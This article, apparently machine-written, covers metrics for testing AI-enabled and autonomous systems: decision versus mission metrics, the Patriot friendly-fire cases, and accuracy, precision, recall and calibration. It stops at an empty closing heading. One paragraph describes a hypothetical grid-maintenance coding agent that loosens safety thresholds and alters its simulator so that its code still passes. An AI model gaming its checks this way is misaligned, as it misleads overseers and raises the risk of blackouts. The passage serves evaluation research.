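# Metrics for AI-Enabled and Autonomous Systems: Measuring Decisions as Well as Mission Outcomes

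## What is measured when a machine makes the decisions?

Metrics for AI-enabled and autonomous systems are the quantities that testers use to judge machines which choose some or all of their own actions, such as driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft and software agents. Each metric has a rule for computing it from observations. Metrics are part of test and evaluation, which means running a system to collect data (the test) and judging what the data show (the evaluation). Engineers have long experience of doing this with machines that people operate. Testers of a lorry measure its load, its range and how often it breaks down, while a driving examiner assesses the driver's judgement. When the lorry drives itself, that judgement becomes a property of the equipment, so testers have to measure it too.

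### AI-enabled and autonomous systems

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the US Department of Defense, distinguishes AI-enabled systems from autonomous ones, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. It defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware, tool or utility that operates "in whole or in part, using AI", and an autonomous system as one with the authority to make decisions without human intervention. A program that marks possible vehicles in satellite photographs for an analyst to check is therefore AI-enabled but not autonomous.

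The department's later *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task and AI as one means of carrying it out. Testers should therefore judge an autonomous system mainly by what it achieves in a mission and an AI component mainly by its technical performance. Delegation can also be partial. For example, one vehicle in the guidebook drives itself on clear roads but pulls over at roadworks and signals for a remote operator.

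Whether AI makes a machine hard to test depends on how the AI was built. If programmers wrote the rules by hand, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the result "just software", and ordinary software testing applies. In machine learning, developers instead supply many examples with corrections, and training produces a procedure that may depend on hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers with no plain meaning. Small changes in the input can change the output. The department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components.

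### Perceive, reason, select

An autonomous machine has to get from sensor readings to an action. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, divides this process into three steps. First, the machine perceives, turning voltages and photon counts into a description such as "there is a dog 12 metres away". Next, it reasons about what follows, for instance where the dog will be in two seconds. Finally, it selects a course of action. The paper uses "select" rather than "decide" because the machine also makes smaller decisions throughout the first two steps. Whether a blur counts as an object, for example, is a decision that a designer had to build in.

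An anti-lock brake goes through a simple version of these steps. The controller compares the reading from one easily understood sensor with a threshold, then either pumps the brake or does not. A tester can vary the reading across its whole range and watch what the brake does.

Other systems take in many kinds of input at once and maintain a world model, an internal database that describes their surroundings and their own condition. They work out possible courses of action themselves instead of picking from a fixed list. Such a system's next action depends on its present inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and the options open to it. The number of combinations grows so fast that engineers call it a state-space explosion. A hypothetical sensor with 100 distinguishable readings needs 100 tests. Ten inputs, far fewer than a single camera image contains, make ten billion combinations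 if each has only ten readings. Testing them all at one per second would take about 317 years.

Sampling does not solve the tester's problem either, according to Sparrow and colleagues. A pollster can generalize from a thousand voters because the pollster knows which population they come from, but nobody knows how often a deployed vehicle will meet each combination of weather, traffic, orders and memory. An enemy may also create difficult combinations on purpose. This is an argument against certainty more than against testing. Sparrow and colleagues still expect a good deal from simulation, and they point to aviation and medical devices, where engineers build a case for safety without exhaustive tests.

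The paper holds that "black box" tests, which show the tester only a system's inputs and final behaviour, cannot verify that its decisions are dependable, even when combined with mission results. In 2018, for example, a test car developed by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Before investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible causes. The car might have misjudged where the pedestrian was, or mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless such as a plastic bag, both faults of perception. It might have wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would be clear of the road in time, a fault of reasoning. Or it might have recognised the danger but left the response to the human safety driver, because its designers had accepted that rule to avoid constant false alarms. Each cause would need a different repair, but an outside observer would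 see the same collision in every case.

### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces traditionally test equipment in two phases, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes for the US Air Force. Developmental testing checks whether the components, and then the assembled product, meet their technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing then checks whether the system can accomplish its mission under conditions as close as possible to combat, with representative personnel at the controls. A system that fails the first phase goes back to its designers. One that fails the second returns to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to the units that will use it.

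Each phase has its own kind of measure. A measure of performance describes the system itself, such as a lorry's top speed or payload. A measure of effectiveness describes the military result of using it, such as the share of convoys that arrive on time. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) found the test agencies mixing the two and ruled the practice unacceptable in *Reporting of Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Results* (2010). Mixing them can mislead because a system may meet every parameter in its contract and still be of little use to a typical crew in combat, or miss some parameters and still measurably improve mission success.

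*DoDI 5000.98* (2024) defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, and operational suitability as the degree to which forces can place and sustain the system satisfactorily in field use. Suitability includes reliability, maintenance, transport, training and safety, so the traditional scheme does address harm, but rather narrowly. The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems illustrates system safety with accidents that hurt "users, equipment, or other systems", which leaves out bystanders. It puts collateral damage under lethality, the heading for the effects of weapons, although a vehicle without weapons can also injure bystanders.

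The two-phase sequence fits AI poorly, and the National Academies committee says it fails. The sequence assumes that a product stays the same after it passes. Developers repeatedly retrain AI models as conditions change, and a fielded model will encounter situations that its training data did not contain. The committee wants testing to continue after deployment, with instruments on the equipment that record the model's inputs when its behaviour shifts.

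### Four levels of measurement

Suppose a driverless vehicle is ordered to deliver four pallets of medical stores from one depot to another 30 kilometres away within 90 minutes. This invented case is close to the driverless cargo vehicle that the Department of Defense uses as an illustration in its guidebook on autonomy. The main road runs through a village, and a longer farm track goes round it. A machine-learning component labels what the cameras pick up, a route planner follows hand-written rules, and a third component combines their outputs to control steering and braking. An operator in a control room can watch the run and take over. On one run, a stopped delivery van blocks the lane in the village. The vehicle can wait, pull out round the van, or turn back and take the track.

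Testers could collect data on this vehicle at four levels.

| Level | What the tester records | A metric computed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vision component's label for each object in a set of test images, beside the correct label | Share of the people in the images that the component finds |
| Single decision | What was really in the road near the van, what the world model contained, the options the vehicle generated and the one it selected | Share of such choices that comply with a stated rule, such as a minimum distance from people |
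| Whole system | Speed, braking distance, breakdowns, calls to the operator | Kilometres per breakdown; operator calls per 100 kilometres |
| Mission | Which pallets arrived, and when | Share of runs that deliver all four pallets within 90 minutes |

The first row is a model metric, the second a decision metric and the fourth a mission metric. A good score at one level does not guarantee a good score at the next. A vision component may find 99 per cent of the people in its test images, but that figure does not measure whether the vehicle slows down for people. The mission metric would be the same whether the vehicle waited behind the van or drove along the pavement to pass it.

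The levels also differ in how hard they are to observe. Testing the model requires only a computer and a set of correctly labeled images. An observer at the receiving depot can record the mission outcome with a clock and a clipboard. Decisions are harder to observe because the tester needs a record of what the vehicle's world model contained when it made the choice, in a form that a person can compare with ground truth, the recorded facts of the scene. Sparrow and colleagues warn that this is difficult because a machine's world model generally looks nothing like a human's, and the information that matters for a good choice changes with the mission. If the designers did not build in a way to log that information, the tester may be unable to score the decision.

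The single decision has the weakest place of the four levels in the traditional scheme. Model and whole-system figures are largely measures of performance, with reliability counted under suitability, and mission figures are measures of effectiveness. A human driver used to make the choice in front of the van, and armed forces relied on training and common sense to get it right. Testing at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a similar gap. Its briefing *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) divides test and evaluation into the AI model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. Human-systems integration concerns the people who use the system, and the other three match the model, whole-system and mission levels. None of the four focuses on the single decision. At the time, the CDAO's shared testing software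 dealt only with models, beginning with image classification and object detection, partly because tools for testing models can serve many missions.

The Department of Defense has since partly filled the gap. Its 2025 guidebook on autonomy follows a four-step version of the sequence (observe, orient, decide, act) and tells testers to examine every step. The topics to investigate under "decide" include how the system settles conflicts between competing behaviours and how it responds to abnormal conditions. The guidebook gives no formulas for measuring these, and it notes that a system's internal software features can be difficult to observe and measure.

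Mission results still matter to the people who fund these systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* covers an October 2026 letter on Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous systems. According to the letter, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale."

### What a metric needs

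To turn "the vehicle should keep a safe distance from people" into a metric, a tester has to supply a definition, a procedure, a unit and a threshold. The definition might be the smallest gap between the bodywork and any person while the vehicle is moving. The procedure might be twenty passes through a mock village, with dummies at surveyed positions and a laser scanner to record the gap. The unit would be metres, and the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable values might be 1.5 metres. These particulars are invented, and another tester could defend different ones, so they have to be written down before the test.

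DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, older guidance for people who write test plans, adds further conditions. The formula and scoring rule must be unambiguous in every scenario. The test must be possible without danger or prohibitive cost. Good scores must correspond to the performance that users want, and the measure must not lead anyone to use unrealistic tactics. The last condition matters for the supply vehicle, which could score perfectly on distance by stopping whenever a person came into view, but would then never deliver the pallets.

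The guidance also recommends continuous measures over pass-or-fail ones. Gaps of 1.4 metres and 5 centimetres both fail the 1.5-metre threshold, but if the tester records only "fail", the difference between them is lost. Continuous data nearly always require fewer test runs for the same statistical confidence, and the tester can still calculate the pass rate from them.

Even official documents use the same term for different measures. The glossary of *DoD Manual 5000.101* defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications that a model makes over a specific dataset. The manual's section on operational testing uses the word for how often the complete system correctly performs its assigned tasks, and lists this measure beside the number of times the system performed unintended tasks. For the supply vehicle, the first measures how often the model is right about images,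 and the second measures how often the vehicle makes its deliveries correctly. The manual also uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, while *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), issued on the same day, uses it for the workload of the user.

A metric is codified when a published standard, rule or official manual fixes both its definition and its test procedure. Two manufacturers who report a codified metric have measured the same thing in the same way, and neither could pick a flattering formula after seeing the results. Model accuracy is only partly codified in US defence, because an official manual defines it but leaves the dataset and the pass mark to each programme. Programmes also choose most of their other measures, in a test strategy required under *DoD Manual 5000.100*. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that the Pentagon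 set up a board in January 2026 that can waive testing rules not required by statute.

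## How can a system succeed at its mission and still decide badly?

The supply vehicle's mission metric records only which pallets arrived and when. The vehicle's choices also affect the people in the village, the parked cars, the other traffic and the farmer's gate on the track, but harm to any of them leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose testers run the delivery 100 times, and on 96 runs all four pallets arrive within 90 minutes. On 9 of those 96, the vehicle does something harmful on the way, such as driving along the pavement to get past the van or forcing a cyclist off the road. Mission success is 96 per cent, but harmless success is 87 per cent. Neither figure would show any harm the vehicle did on the four failed runs.

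The mission score of 96 per cent doesn't determine the harmless success rate of 87 per cent. With 96 deliveries, harmless success could be anything from 0 to 96 per cent. The mission score can also rank two versions of the vehicle in the wrong order. If a software update raised deliveries to 98 but harmful deliveries to 15, the mission score would improve by two points while harmless success fell to 83 per cent. The testers would notice the fall only if they had monitored the road as well as the depot and had decided beforehand what to count as harm.

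### Good results from bad decisions, and the reverse

Counting harm can still miss bad decisions, because some of the 87 harmless deliveries may have been harmless only by luck. For example, the vehicle might pull out round the van where a bend hides the oncoming lane, and nothing happens to be coming. If this manoeuvre causes a collision once in 200 attempts, a vehicle that did it on all 100 runs would still have about a 61 per cent chance of finishing the test without a collision.

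Sound decisions can also end badly. The vehicle might take the farm track because the map is current and the ground is dry, and then a culvert collapses under it. The pallets arrive late and the run counts as a failure, although a careful human driver with the same information would have taken the same route.

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a paper on test methods from the Institute for Defense Analyses. A decision can be the best one available on the information at hand and still fail, and a mission can fail because the system carried out a good plan poorly. They call a decision appropriate when it advances "the full set of goals" relevant to the mission. To judge decisions, they want testers to record progress during a mission as well as its result, much as a coach in American football can judge play calls better from the yards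 gained on each play than from the final score. This helps testers separate good choices from lucky ones, but it does little to reveal harm outside the objective if they measure only progress towards that objective.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system had a nearly perfect mission record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but its use also involved fatal errors. The system has a radar, a control station and launchers. In automatic mode, it fires at a target it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. Its assigned job in Iraq was to intercept tactical ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

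The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot had to defend. The board declared eight of the interceptions successes, based on observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles hurt coalition forces or caused damage. The board called the missile defence "a substantial success".

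Even this score depends on which missiles are counted. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that an Army history of the campaign did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several other missiles fired at US forces and Kuwait.

In the same weeks, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the missile hit, killing the pilot and navigator, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. According to the inquiry's explanation, reproduced in a pilots' forum thread, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from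 all over the world, and the Tornado's flight path matched them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's electronic system for identifying itself as friendly had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a loss of power, although the equipment had seemed normal to the crew.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how an attempt to prevent another shootdown led to the second one. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. A battalion officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But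 the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

Patriot's mission score of nine out of nine does not show how often it made this kind of mistake, and that rate depends on the denominator. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US units, two of which (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board cites about 41,000 coalition flights, or one shootdown for every 20,500 flights. The first rate is useful to a commander deciding how far to trust the next shot, and the second to a pilot about to take off.

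Luck had hidden the problem in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from that war of near misses with friendly aircraft, caused by the same sort of misclassification in automatic mode. Because the near misses did no harm, the Army left the war overconfident in the system, then reduced the crews' experience and training. Hawley's review of the records found that operational tests had also exposed the misclassifications, but neither software upgrades nor training fully fixed them. The Army therefore had evidence of bad decisions besides the mission score, and a better metric would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on it.

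The Army's inquiry then showed how easily an outcome can bias people's judgement of a decision. It recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer, concluding that he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The shootdowns eventually harmed the mission too. After the second one, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it was fortunate that Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept.

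### Optimising an incomplete score

A mission score can cause harm as well as miss it, if developers use the score to tune a system or buyers use it to choose between systems. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out conditions under which this is bound to happen.

In the model, a person values L quantities in the world, and more of any one is better. The quantities compete for limited resources, so they cannot all increase without limit. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The machine then keeps raising its score as far as the resources allow.

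If the machine settles in a final state, every quantity left out of the objective will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a quantity that the objective includes. This would raise the score, so the machine could not have been in a final state.

The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. A system that maximises those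 two pushes each to about 7.1 and lets the others fall to zero. Compared with the best state, the combined score for revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

The loss stops there because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more resources. A second theorem covers worlds without such a stop. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, for any given level of value, the set of possible states with at least that value is compact.) Under this assumption, the machine will eventually push the value to the person below any given level, provided that some quantity omitted from its objective can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: if the assumption fails, there is some incomplete objective that a machine can pursue to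 the limit without a guaranteed loss of this kind. The assumption holds, for instance, when some technical conditions are met and each quantity matters less and less, relative to the resources it requires, as its amount grows.

The supply vehicle has limited time and road space, and waiting for a pedestrian or leaving a wide gap slows it down. A developer who tries thousands of settings for the route planner and keeps whichever delivers most often will therefore tend to keep settings that send the vehicle close to people, though nobody intended it. Buyers can have the same effect if they reward only mission results. The Pentagon's Project Agincourt would run this risk if the judges of its competitions and exercises did not count harm.

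The theorems allow for some uses of an incomplete score to be harmless. In the recommendation example, the true value rises at first and falls only as optimisation continues. Early tuning of the vehicle might remove faults that made it both late and dangerous. An omitted quantity, such as the vehicle's colour, need not suffer if it does not compete for the same resources. The theorems also assume that the objective never changes.

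Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways to keep a machine from sacrificing quantities that its objective omits. The first is to require the machine to leave every omitted quantity unchanged. This solves the problem in theory, but it is hard to build when the list of omitted quantities is long and partly unknown. The second is to revise the objective regularly. A person picks the quantities that currently matter most, lets the machine improve them for a short time, then checks the result and picks again. This yields steady gains if the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react. Without the assumption about waste, the only plan with a guaranteed result is to switch the machine off at once. Metrics for testing therefore need revision as the system improves, since the latest version may have learned to sacrifice variables that were safe to ignore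 last year.

### Is the mission just badly written?

A commander could object that nobody orders a vehicle to deliver pallets by any means necessary. Military orders are subject to the law of armed conflict and to rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire. On this view, a vehicle that drives along the pavement has failed its mission, and a tester who records a success has specified the mission wrongly. The vehicle's true mission success would then be 87 per cent, and the fault would lie in the specification rather than in mission metrics generally.

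Some testing specialists lean toward defining bad decisions in terms of goals. Porter and colleagues remark in a footnote that people who imagine AI systems making inappropriate decisions often end up describing programmers who failed to specify all the common-sense goals. Sparrow and colleagues reject mission results as sufficient evidence of good decisions, but they still define a bad choice as one that conflicts with the mission's goals and priorities even though the system understood the situation correctly.

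The Tornado inquiry supports the objection up to a point. The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado* lists the wide classification criteria and the weak rules of engagement among the contributory factors. Both were written specifications that could have been better. But the battery had broken no rule. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that it misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". A tester who checked the shot against those rules, using the computer's classification of the target, would have marked it compliant.

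An order not to fire on friendly aircraft cannot protect an aircraft that the computer has labelled as a missile. Testers can still count the error if the metric covers it, because they can compare the target with ground truth afterwards. A proper specification therefore has to cover what testers record as well as what the system must do.

A harder problem for the objection is that nobody can list every omitted goal in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts. Both have to turn what they want into terms that someone or something else can carry out, and both leave some of it out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who counts "omitting something from the objective that you do actually care about" among the most common patterns of failure.

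In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to measure how much a designer would have to write down. They study objectives that score outcomes, as mission metrics do, rather than actions. In their hypothetical example, a very capable coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An engineer who had thought of either trick could have ruled it out, and the researchers accept that designers can usually patch any single failure once they have found it, but the number of possible failures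 makes the problem hard.

Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The other term, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where that average is highest. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least a million times D, because the agent may be unable to reach any given safe outcome and the objective therefore has to identify a great many alternatives.

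This strongly supports the reply, but the assumptions are severe. The agent knows its environment fully and optimises without restraint, which no supply vehicle does. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, where learning about one member reveals something about the whole group but nothing outside it. They argue that the burden would still be enormous, and leave other kinds of generalisation to later work. Yet ordinary rules generalise widely. "Keep 1.5 metres from people" protects a child, a cyclist and a man carrying a ladder, even if its author thought of none of them. The same paper proves that, under mild conditions, even an objective containing very little information can do some good if designers limit how hard the system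 optimises it.

Other goals are hard to measure. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, suggest dividing harm to non-combatants into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm, with measures for each. They concede that some ethical principles may have no satisfactory metric, and leave those to the commander's judgement. A pass rate computed from a mission statement leaves out any such principle, even if the statement includes it.

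The objection is right about known harms. Programmes that already have rules of engagement, traffic law and a history of accidents have little excuse for leaving them out of the success rate. But nobody can write a complete definition of the mission before watching the system work, and even a complete one would still count a run as a success when a bad decision happened to cause no harm. Combining every rule into a single pass mark would also hide which rule the system broke. For the supply vehicle, it makes more sense to report the 96 and the 87 side by side, list the harms separately and keep the logs. If a villager later complains that the vehicle has been blocking the ambulance station, which nobody had thought to list, the testers can go back through the logs and correct the 87.

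## What do accuracy scores tell a tester?

The supply vehicle can leave room for people only if it has detected them. Before the vehicle moves, testers can run its vision component on images whose contents they already know and measure how well it detects people. The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems lists accuracy, precision and recall as metrics for this. The department's AI guidebook adds the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. All four are calculated from the same table of counts.

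### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the testers use 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a person. For each image, the component reports whether it contains a person. A table called a confusion matrix sorts these reports by whether the image actually contains a person.

| | Component reports a person | Component reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives (misses) |
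| Nobody present | 60 false positives (false alarms) | 840 true negatives |

The four metrics follow from the counts:

- Accuracy = correct reports / all images = 930/1,000 = 93 per cent
- Precision = true positives / all reports of a person = 90/150 = 60 per cent
- Recall = true positives / all images with a person = 90/100 = 90 per cent
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 72 per cent

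A component can score high accuracy without doing anything useful. One that never reported a person would classify 900 of these images correctly, for an accuracy of 90 per cent. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives a more extreme example, a useless program that would be 99.99999 per cent accurate because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

Precision and recall expose such a program because neither counts true negatives. The guidebook warns that this omission makes both metrics misleading where true negatives matter to the mission. True negatives matter for the supply vehicle, which has to keep driving when the road is clear.

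F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A component with perfect recall and 1 per cent precision gets an F1 of about 2 per cent, though the ordinary average would be over 50 per cent. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Suppose another component raises only 7 false alarms on the same images but misses 40 people. Its F1 is also 72 per cent, and its accuracy is higher, at 95 per cent, although it misses four times as many people. The guidebook notes that in most real missions, decision makers care which of two models with the same F1 they get.

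### Why rare events produce false alarms

Recall depends only on the images that contain people. Accuracy and precision also depend on the proportion of images that contain people, which testers choose when they assemble the test. The proportion in real use, called the base rate, may be very different.

Suppose a robot drives ahead of the supply vehicle and checks the road for mines, one point at a time. Testers try it on 100 points with a mine and 100 without. It detects 99 of the mines and raises 5 false alarms, so its accuracy is 97 per cent, and 95 per cent of its alarms are real.

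Few roads have a mine at every second point. Bayes' theorem gives the precision to expect at any other base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of clear points that set off an alarm, which was 5 per cent in this test. The table shows precision for a robot that detects 99 per cent of mines, at false-alarm rates of 5 and 1 per cent.

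| Points with a mine | Real alarms, if 5% of clear points set one off | Real alarms, if 1% of clear points set one off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% |

If 100 of 100,000 points contain mines, the better robot finds 99 of them. It also raises false alarms at 1 per cent of the 99,900 clear points, which is 999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real.

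Accuracy would be a poor guide here too, because a machine that never raised an alarm would be right at 99.9 per cent of the points, compared with 99 per cent for the robot.

A robot with a precision of 9 per cent can still be useful. Engineers would have to examine 1,098 points instead of 100,000, and the chance of a mine at a point the robot marked clear would be about 1 in 99,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 across all points. Whether that is good enough depends on how long each examination takes and whether the crew still believes the alarms after ten false ones in a row.

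Testers can therefore measure recall and the false-alarm rate on a large enough sample with a convenient proportion of mines, rather than burying mines at a realistic density. They can then calculate precision for a range of base rates, which is safer than using a single figure because an enemy decides where to lay the mines.

The calculation assumes that the two measured rates will hold on the real road, but they may not if the test mines were metal and the enemy's are plastic. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends breaking accuracy down by sub-class and comparing the data used to build a system with data from the place where it will work. For the robot, this would mean measuring recall separately for each type of mine and each kind of road surface.

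### Which mistake is worse?

A system with the same accuracy scores on two missions could suit one and not the other, because how much an error matters depends on the mission. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that identifies vehicles in overhead images. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms could overwhelm a user who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, the user has time to check false alarms, and missed vehicles are the greater worry.

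Testers can put the costs into the metric:

total cost = (false alarms × cost of a false alarm) + (misses × cost of a miss)

Which of the two vision components from the first test is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If each error counts as 1 penalty point, the original component gets 70 points and its rival 47, so the rival is better, as the accuracy scores suggested. If a miss counts as 50 points and a false alarm still counts as 1, the original gets 560 and the rival 2,007, so the original is better. The ranking changes when a miss counts about 1.8 times as much as a false alarm.

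That point depends on the base rate. On a road where only one image in 1,000 contains a person, false alarms make up a much larger share of the errors. With the same error rates, the original component is then the better choice only if a miss is more than about 196 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that ratio when the choice is between braking needlessly and hitting someone, but a tester can't determine it from the images. The Department of Defense tells testers to consult the people who will use the system, and to check that both the training and the test metrics reflect how much those people value precision and recall.

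In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by the total harm from their errors when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. A tester who ranks models by accuracy therefore treats the two errors as equally harmful, even without saying so. The paper also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three AI conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, while the third, on health, favoured a measure of how well a model ranks cases.

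### Can the vehicle trust its own confidence?

Many components produce a number between 0 and 1 for each image and report a person when the number passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people and raises more false alarms. Testers often plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. This graph, called a ROC curve, shows how much the false-alarm rate rises with each gain in recall.

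A confidence score is more useful if it is a sound estimate of probability. A component that detects people is calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the images it scores at 0.8 contain a person. Turri and colleagues point out that confidence scores often go unverified and are useful only when calibrated.

When scores are calibrated, the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm determines the threshold. Suppose a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the probability of a person is p, driving on has an expected harm of 49p, and slowing down has an expected harm of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 0.02, so the vehicle should slow down whenever its confidence that a person is present is above 0.02. An overconfident component that assigns 0.01 to images with a true probability of 0.1 would make the vehicle drive on when it should slow down, even though the rule is correct.

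The Brier score measures the quality of these probabilities. For each image, the tester takes the stated probability p and the truth y, which is 1 if a person is present and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the image contains a person and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is zero. If a component assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of ten images and six contain a person, its score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. If it had assigned 0.6 to each, its score would have been 0.24. The second score is better because 0.9 was overconfident and 0.6 matches the share of images that contain a person, but the predictions still don't help a tester tell which images those are.

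The Brier score also depends on how well a component distinguishes images that contain a person from those that don't, which calibration alone does not measure. A component that gave 0.1 to all 1,000 test images would be perfectly calibrated, since 100 of them contain a person, but it would be useless to the vehicle. Its Brier score would be 0.09, which is lower than 0.24 but doesn't show that the component is better, because people are rare in one set of images and common in the other. Brier scores are comparable only between components tested on the same data.

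Flores and colleagues explain that the score equals the average cost of errors over every possible balance between false alarms and misses, if the user always sets the best threshold. Medical statisticians had objected that this average includes balances no doctor would accept. Flores and colleagues respond with a version of the score restricted to a plausible range. This version would suit a vehicle whose owners agree that a miss is worse than a false alarm but can't settle on whether it is 50 or 500 times worse.

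### Labels that overlap or shade into each other

A real vision component has to recognise several classes of object, and there are two common ways to average its results across them. Suppose it finds 891 of 900 cars and 60 of 100 people. The macro-average is the mean of the recall for each class, 99 and 60 per cent, which is 79.5 per cent. The micro-average pools all the objects and gives 95.1 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a supplier who reports only the micro-average hides the fact that the component missed 40 of the 100 people. For a vehicle that drives through villages, the supplier should report the recall for people separately.

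Some labels are subcategories of others. The Department of Defense's guidebook mentions a classifier of animals in which "primate" includes chimp, gorilla and human. If the vehicle labels a cyclist as "person", the label is correct but less specific. It may be specific enough for braking but too vague for predicting how fast the cyclist will move. Other labels overlap. A woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, but she could become a cyclist in two seconds. A tester who allows only one correct label will count some harmless answers as errors. It makes more sense to record how much harm each confusion could do, because mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian might do little harm, while mistaking one for a plastic bag could be fatal.

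Other properties are matters of degree, such as the depth of water on the road. As with the vehicle's distance from people, testers learn more from how many centimetres the system's estimate is off by than from whether it correctly chose "flooded" or "dry".

For some outputs, such as generated images, there may be no correct answer. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* therefore defines accuracy as the probability of an "acceptable" response. This lets the metric apply to more kinds of output, but someone has to decide what is acceptable.

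### When the answer key is missing or wrong

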